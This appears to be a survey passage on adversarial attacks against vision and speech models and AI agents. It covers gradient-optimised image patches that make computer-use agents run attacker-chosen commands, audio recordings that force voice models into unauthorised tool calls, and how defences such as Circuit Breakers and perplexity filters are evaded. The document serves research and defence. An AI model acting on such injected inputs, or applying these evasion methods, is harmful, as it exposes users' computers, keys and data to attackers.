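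Cleaning can still make an attack easier to notice. On average, the peak amplitude of Carlini and Wagner's changes to speech recordings was about 3% of the recording's own peak. Making the changes survive random noise would raise that to about 9%, and making them survive MP3 compression would raise it to about 16%. A stranger hiding an instruction in someone else's recording might not be able to add that much sound without being noticed, but a user attacking a voice assistant directly would not need to hide it.

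Speech models could also use adversarial training, since the path from sound samples to the encoder's vectors is differentiable. The main difficulty would be the number of attack steps. AudioHijack took 2,000 or more to force a reply, which is far too many for a training loop. The defender would need a shorter attack, such as one that only pushes the encoder's vectors away from their usual values.

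### Training text models on embeddings

A full run of GCG, a text attack, tests 256,000 suffixes for a single request. If a backward pass takes as much computing as three forward passes, as Rando and colleagues assume, adding a full GCG run to a training step would multiply the computing needed by about 64,500. Adding a ten-step PGD attack on an image multiplies it by only 11.

By 2024, researchers were training text models against attacks on embeddings. Schwinn and colleagues' embedding attack needed nine steps on average to make a model agree to a request, so it can be used in training about as easily as an image attack. The attacker adds a small change δ to the embeddings of a harmful request, and the model learns to refuse anyway.

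Such training should help somewhat against text attacks, because every text is also a sequence of embeddings. A model that refused at every point in the embedding space would refuse every text. But training can cover only a limited distance around the requests in the training set, and swapping one token for another can move an embedding much further than that. A request in quite different words may lie outside the covered area. Some of the training also goes toward vectors that don't correspond to any text.

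Results for models trained on text attacks suggest that the type of attack matters. R2D2, which trained against GCG, mostly withstood random search but usually failed against a handwritten prompt. StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, which also trained on known attacks, failed almost every time against the new attacks that Nasr and colleagues tried. None of these defences trained on embedding attacks, so the results are only indirect evidence about that method.

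Image models are easier to defend than text models because PGD is close to the strongest attack within its perturbation limit. Training on PGD therefore prepares a model for most of what an attacker can do within that limit. No text attack comes close to covering everything people can write, so a text model trained on one kind of attack can still be vulnerable to others.

### Circuit Breakers and the perplexity test

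Andy Zou, who led the GCG paper, and colleagues developed Circuit Breakers in 2024. The method trains a model to disrupt the internal activations that lead to harmful replies, which often turns the reply into gibberish. Because it doesn't rely on recognising attacks, the kind of input should matter less. Rando and colleagues tested this on Chameleon by protecting it with a version trained only on text, then optimising new images and GCG texts against the protected model.

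| Attack | Success without Circuit Breakers | Success with Circuit Breakers | Refusals with Circuit Breakers | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 1.3% | 81.3% | – |
| Picture, one-hot shortcut | 71.3% | 0.0% | 66.2% | −1.14 |
| Picture, embedding shortcut | 70.0% | 3.8% | 64.6% | −1.21 |
| Text (GCG) | 63.8% | 10.0% | 37.5% | +2.51 |

Text training clearly protected the model against these pictures too. Whether it protected better against pictures than against text is less certain, since 3.8% and 10.0% are three and eight requests out of 80. In another test, each attack was optimised on 20 requests and tried on others. Pictures made with the embedding shortcut succeeded 10.0% of the time, and GCG 1.3%. All the picture results depended on this shortcut, which replaces the real tokenizer.

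The attacks often stopped the model from refusing but didn't get a useful answer. With GCG, 52.5% of the replies were neither refusals nor successes. Rando and colleagues didn't count a reply as a success if it contained more than 15 unusual characters, because the judge sometimes mistook gibberish for a harmful answer. Their attacks still aimed for an agreeable opening, but an attacker who knew about Circuit Breakers would also aim for a readable continuation.

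The low rates in the table don't mean that Circuit Breakers is secure. It withstood two gradient attacks, but a later learned attack by Nasr and colleagues, which used fluent text, succeeded against it every time on text models. A picture attack designed for Circuit Breakers might succeed much more often than 3.8% of the time, just as stronger attacks overturned early results for many image defences.

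The last column of the table covers a different defence, the filter that uses perplexity to reject gibberish. Perplexity measures how improbable a sequence of tokens is under a language model, and GCG suffixes usually raise it. Chameleon also predicts image tokens, so Rando and colleagues could calculate perplexity for pictures as well. They compared prompts containing adversarial pictures with prompts containing 50 ordinary ones.

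The adversarial pictures had lower perplexity than the ordinary ones, so a filter that rejects high perplexity, if strict enough to catch them, would reject the ordinary pictures first. A filter could instead look for unusually low perplexity, but an attacker using pictures could keep perplexity in the normal range just by adding another differentiable term to the loss.

The perplexity filter doesn't catch all text attacks. A GCG suffix optimised on 10 requests raised perplexity by only 0.14, compared with 3.02 for one optimised on 20. Attacks in ordinary English don't have to raise it at all. In adapter-based models, this form of the filter can't be applied to images, because the encoder's vectors aren't tokens and so have no probability under the language model.

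## 2025–2026: Agents that read screens and listen to speech

An agent that operates a computer takes a screenshot, chooses an action such as a click or a command, carries it out and takes another screenshot. Everything on the screen goes into the model, including pictures that strangers have posted. A voice agent processes all the audio in the recordings its user asks about. An outsider can therefore feed optimised pixels or sound samples to a model that can act. But an outsider controls much less of the input than someone attacking their own chatbot, and may not have the model's weights.

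### What a stranger can change on a screen

*MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025) attacked agents in Windows Agent Arena, Microsoft's test environment for agents that use a Windows computer. Each agent has three parts. A screen parser finds the buttons, icons and text in a screenshot, draws numbered boxes around them and writes a list describing them. A vision-language model, usually the 11-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision, reads the annotated screenshot, the list and the user's request, then writes commands as computer code. A third component runs the code.

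The attacker puts an optimised picture, which the researchers call a malicious image patch, in a desktop background or a social media post. When the patch appears in a screenshot, it is meant to make the model write a harmful program the attacker has chosen. The researchers used two programs, 33 and 52 tokens long. One filled up the computer's memory, and the other opened a pornographic website.

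The patch covered about a seventh of the screenshot in the desktop setting and slightly less in the social media one. The attacker did not control the rest of the screen or the 4,000 to 6,000 tokens of text that the model read alongside the screenshot.

A screenshot stores colour values as whole numbers, so the attackers rounded the patch after every optimisation step. They let each colour value change by up to 25 on a 0–255 scale in the social media post, and by an average limit of about three in the desktop background. Rounding has little effect when the limit is 25.

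The agent also shrinks the screenshot to fit the model's input size, which blends neighbouring pixels and can erase fine patterns. The resizing code may not have a usable gradient, so the researchers replaced it with a differentiable approximation during optimisation.

The screen parser has no gradient. It could also disrupt the attack, because a patch that changed the parser's boxes would change the input the attacker had optimised for. Aichberger and colleagues ran the parser beforehand, treated its output as fixed, and put the patch in a part of the screen where the parser drew no boxes. They checked regularly whether the patch had caused the parser to draw boxes there, and it never had. They didn't need a surrogate gradient, because the patch also reaches the model directly as part of the screenshot.

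The attacker's hardest constraint was not knowing what the user would ask or what else would be on the screen. The table gives success rates when the model always picks its most probable token. A success means the model wrote the harmful program exactly.

| Test | Background, memory program | Background, website program | Post, memory program | Post, website program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch made for one request and one screen, same request and screen | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
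| Same patch, new requests | 91% | 78% | 57% | 100% |
| Same patch, new screens | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Patch made for 144 combinations, new requests and screens | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Same patch, new requests and screens, different parser | 59% | 40% | 62% | 98% |

A patch made for one screen never worked on another. Optimising on 12 requests and 12 screens together eliminated this failure in this test. Patches made for many combinations of request and screen still worked on new combinations 75% to 90% of the time when the model sampled its tokens with ordinary randomness. Randomness lowers the success rate because every token in the program has to be correct. If each of 52 tokens has a 99% chance of being correct, the full sequence appears only 59% of the time.

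Image patches took much more computing when the attacker had to prepare for situations they couldn't see. On the desktop, a patch for one request and one screen took at most 600 steps. The general patch took 20,000 steps with eight combinations each, or 160,000 forward and backward passes through the model. A full GCG run tests 256,000 suffixes, though it covers only one request.

The researchers also tried patches that appeared partway through a task. They asked the agent to summarise the latest posts on a social media site, which took it one to ten steps to reach. The patch worked on new versions of the page 67% of the time with the memory program and 42% of the time with the website program.

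For the "new screens" in these tests, the researchers moved the desktop icons and changed the other posts but kept the patch in the same place. They assumed that no icon would cover it and that the attacker's post would be at the top of the feed.

### How many bits fit in a patch

A patch limit removes most of the numbers an attacker could adjust. The full screenshot in these tests measured 3,239 by 2,159 pixels, or about 21 million colour values. If each value can move up to 25 steps either way, it has 51 options, or 5.67 bits, which comes to 119 million bits for the whole screen. The patch in the social media post measured 900 by 900 pixels, so it had

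900 × 900 × 3 × 5.67 ≈ 13.8 million bits

Shrinking the screenshot removes more bits. If the agent reduces it to a third of its width and height, the patch becomes 300 by 300 pixels and holds about 1.5 million bits, still nearly 5,000 times the 312 bits in a 20-token suffix.

The image encoder discards most of these bits. For a stricter count, we can assume that the model turns the whole screenshot into 1,024 tokens of 13 bits each, as Chameleon does with a picture. A seventh of those is about 146 tokens, or 1,900 bits, which is still about six times as many as the suffix has. That is also more than enough to specify the 52-token program, which would take only about 880 bits even if its tokens were random.

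### From the right words to a completed action

Aichberger and colleagues counted an attack as successful once the model had written the harmful program, because the agent would then run it. In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) also measured what happened afterwards. They put a 700-by-500-pixel patch in a fixed place on two web pages they had made, then sent five open agents to the pages in isolated virtual machines. Each user request was harmless, such as creating a work log. The attacker wanted the agent to open a terminal and run one of 15 commands, including ones to copy a private key, change a configuration file and stop a service.

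The researchers tested each agent on 120 cases, one for each combination of 15 commands, two pages and four harmless requests. They recorded whether the model produced the target text in offline tests, whether the agent's software recognised the live output as the intended action, and whether the computer ended up in the state the attacker wanted.

| Model behind the agent | Target text, offline | Action recognised, live | Action completed, live |
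|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100% | 25.0% | 0% |
| All 600 cases | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

Measuring only the model's text would have overstated the danger about fourfold. For UI-TARS, it would have shown a 100% success rate for an attack that never worked. The average for completed actions also depends heavily on one model, Qwen3.5-4B, which accounted for 67 of the 122 completed attacks. Across the other four agents, 11% of attacks were completed.

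Much of the loss came from these small agents being unreliable. UI-TARS clicked in the wrong places or repeated actions, EvoCUA kept inspecting the page without acting, and Aguvis often wrote explanations or malformed commands. The agents weren't resisting the attack in these cases, so a more capable agent might complete more of the attacker's commands. It might also be better at recognising commands unrelated to the user's request, and these tests can't show which effect would be larger.

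Some of the loss also came from the web page, because Liu and colleagues had optimised the patch on stored screenshots, and a live browser renders, crops and compresses it slightly differently. The patch's position mattered most. In a separate test, the model produced the target text in 11 of 12 trials with the patch in its original place, but in none of 96 trials with it moved to eight other places nearby.

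That makes an attack on a real page harder, because where a picture appears depends on the window size, the zoom level and how far the agent has scrolled. An attacker could try optimising for many positions at once, as Aichberger and colleagues did for many screens. But Bailey and colleagues' patch had to be several times larger to work anywhere in a picture than to work in one fixed place.

The 20.3% could be too high or too low for other agents. All four harmless requests required the agent to open a terminal, so the attacker only had to change what the agent typed there. An agent booking a train ticket would have to do something much further from its task. But Aichberger and colleagues' agent ran whatever code the model wrote, so their patches could deliver the whole attack in one reply. With such an agent, fewer attacks would probably produce the intended text but fail to cause the action.

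A completed attack may also be hard for the user to notice. In one of Liu and colleagues' cases, the agent opened a terminal, copied a file for the attacker, and went back to installing the program the user had asked for.

### Voice models that can use tools

In AudioHijack, Chen and colleagues' attack on speech models, the attacker does not know the user's request, as with a patch on a screen. The researchers therefore optimised each recording on 100 different user instructions. On Voxtral-Mini, Mistral's small speech model, recordings optimised on a single pair of instructions caused the intended behaviour 18% to 65% of the time, compared with at least 77% for recordings optimised on many instructions.

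The tool-use tests covered the three models that supported tools. Each model could search the web, download a file, list calendar entries and send an email. An attack succeeded if the model called the tool the attacker wanted, with correct syntax and the attacker's chosen details. Ranges in the table cover two reply formats that the attacker tried to force.

| Action the attacker wanted | Ultravox-v5 | Phi-4-Multimodal | Voxtral-Mini |
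|---|---|---|---|
| Search for a chosen phrase | 99–100% | 91–92% | 91–96% |
| Download a chosen file | 86–100% | 78–83% | 89–95% |
| List calendar entries and email them to the attacker | 95% | 83% | 59% |

These rates are much higher than *AgentHijack*'s, partly because the task is shorter. A tool call is one structured line of text, while a computer-use agent has to find a terminal, open it and type in the right place. The voice tests also used a simple set-up with four tools, not a finished assistant on a phone or smart speaker. Their results are more comparable to Liu and colleagues' 47% for recognised actions than to the 20.3% for completed ones.

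Voxtral-Mini's figure was 59% in part because the model often asked the user to confirm before sending the email, which stopped the attack unless the user agreed.

The closest equivalent of a patch limit is a limit on how much of a long recording the attacker can change. Chen and colleagues optimised 15 seconds of audio inside recordings of different lengths to make the smallest model claim it couldn't hear anything. The attack succeeded 97% of the time in a one-minute recording and 58% in a ten-minute one. Changing 30 seconds (5%) of the ten-minute recording raised the rate to 89%. Making the attack on the ten-minute recording took 107 minutes on two graphics cards.

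Other work on sound has tried to elicit harmful replies. In *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial*, Dingeto, Kwon and colleagues (2026) jailbroke five open audio models with average success rates of 60% to 78%, but they did not test tool use.

Defences that rely on the model's own judgement did little in Chen and colleagues' tests. Warning Voxtral-Mini about injections and showing it examples lowered the success rate by less than seven percentage points for most kinds of attack. When the model compared its reply with the user's instruction, it caught 28% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of ordinary replies. A detector based on which parts of the input the model attended to caught 93% of the attacks, but only 69% after the attackers adapted to it. Adapting lowered the attacks' success rate by at most ten percentage points.

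Aichberger and colleagues suggest having a separate program do the check using only the user's request and the planned action. A patch can't affect this program directly, because the program never receives the screenshot. The program would still have to judge whether an action fits the request, and file downloads and terminal commands often do.

### Attacking an agent without its weights

The main objection to all these results is that the attacker had the weights. Liu and colleagues optimised every patch on the same model they attacked. Aichberger and colleagues made a single patch for three Llama 3.2 Vision models at once, which is harder. This took about 74,000 steps, and the patch worked more than 90% of the time on each model. It never worked on a fourth Llama 3.2 model, the 90-billion-parameter base model, although the version Meta had trained to follow instructions was one of the three.

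An attack can therefore fail even on a model closely related to the one it was made for. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) studied more than 40 models and found no image jailbreak that transferred broadly, only partial transfer between models with the same starting point. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest result since then: its images succeeded 77.1% of the time on average against ten commercial models, including versions of GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1.

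However, the 2026 attack has a much easier goal than taking over an agent, which is to make a model describe a different picture from the one a person sees. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) counts an attack as successful if the reply reflects the target picture's content instead of the original's. The attacker only has to use open image encoders to move the picture's features towards those of the target, and different encoders may represent what a picture shows in similar ways. The attacker has no such room for error when the target is a 52-token program.

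Jailbreaks seem to fall between the two. In *Seeing No Evil* (2026), images optimised on Qwen-VL, an open model, drew unsafe replies from GPT-4o 17.0% of the time, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet 29.6% and from Gemini 1.5 Pro 34.8%. These models are much older than the ones Nie and colleagues attacked, and the attacks had different limits on pixel changes, so the figures give only a rough ordering.

An attacker doesn't always need to make the agent write an exact command, though. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026) describes a picture that steers which product a shopping agent selects. The researchers optimised one picture on three open models, and it also worked on versions of those models that had received further training. An agent can buy the wrong product without writing any unusual command, and pictures that make a model misidentify what they show might be enough to cause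 this on closed models too.

Voice models give the best evidence that attacks can work on commercial services, at least when the company has published a related model. Chen and colleagues made recordings using open copies of Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral-Mini, then sent them to Microsoft's and Mistral's commercial versions. The recordings triggered unauthorised tool use 58% of the time on Microsoft's service and 65% on Mistral's. The rate was 41% on Voxtral Small, a larger Mistral model that has the same audio encoder as Voxtral-Mini but a different language model. Attempts to make Voxtral Small give the user an exact phishing link succeeded only 14% of the time.

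These rates cover only attacks that had already succeeded on the open copy. Averaged over the five tests in the table above, the attack succeeded about 85% of the time on Phi-4-Multimodal and 86% on Voxtral-Mini. If the attempts that failed on these open copies would also fail on the services, the overall rates would be about 50% for Microsoft's and 56% for Mistral's. Chen and colleagues say transfer across model families is still insufficient. They reported the attacks to both companies.

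Aichberger and colleagues answer the access objection partly by pointing to scale. If agents became as common as chatbots, with hundreds of millions of users, a patch that worked on one user in a million would still compromise hundreds of computers. The attacker runs the optimisation once and can post the picture many times. The patches could also spread by themselves if the forced action included sharing the post, though the researchers left testing this to future work.

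The argument is reasonable for agents that run on popular open models, since one patch can work against several of them. It is weaker for agents whose developers keep the weights private, because the success rate there might be zero, and then the attack would fail no matter how many users those agents have.

### Instructions anyone can write

An attacker can also write an instruction in ordinary words on a web page. This needs no gradients or weights, and the same sentence can work on many models because they all read the same language. Aichberger and colleagues cite earlier work in which human-written injections and deceptive pop-ups misled computer-use agents, including some built on the leading models of the time. Nasr and colleagues' readable English texts also got past Meta-SecAlign's training on almost every agent task.

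Written attacks also avoid the worst practical problem with patches, which is that small changes to the image can break them. In Liu and colleagues' tests, moving the patch a short way stopped it working altogether. A sentence keeps its meaning when it moves a few centimetres down the page, or when the screenshot is compressed or shrunk, as long as the letters stay legible.

People and filters are less likely to notice a patch than a written command. A user who sees a command to their assistant on a web page may become suspicious, and software can search the page's text for instructions, but an optimised picture contains no words to find. Larger pixel changes make a patch easier to see, however, and Liu and colleagues allowed changes of up to 32 brightness steps, four times the limit of eight that researchers often use for changes that are hard to see.

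Hiding an attack from people also matters less as agents do more work unsupervised. Chen and colleagues point out that self-hosted assistants such as OpenClaw can collect media from web pages and messages automatically. If nobody looks at the page, an attacker whose written instructions get past the software has little reason to optimise an image.
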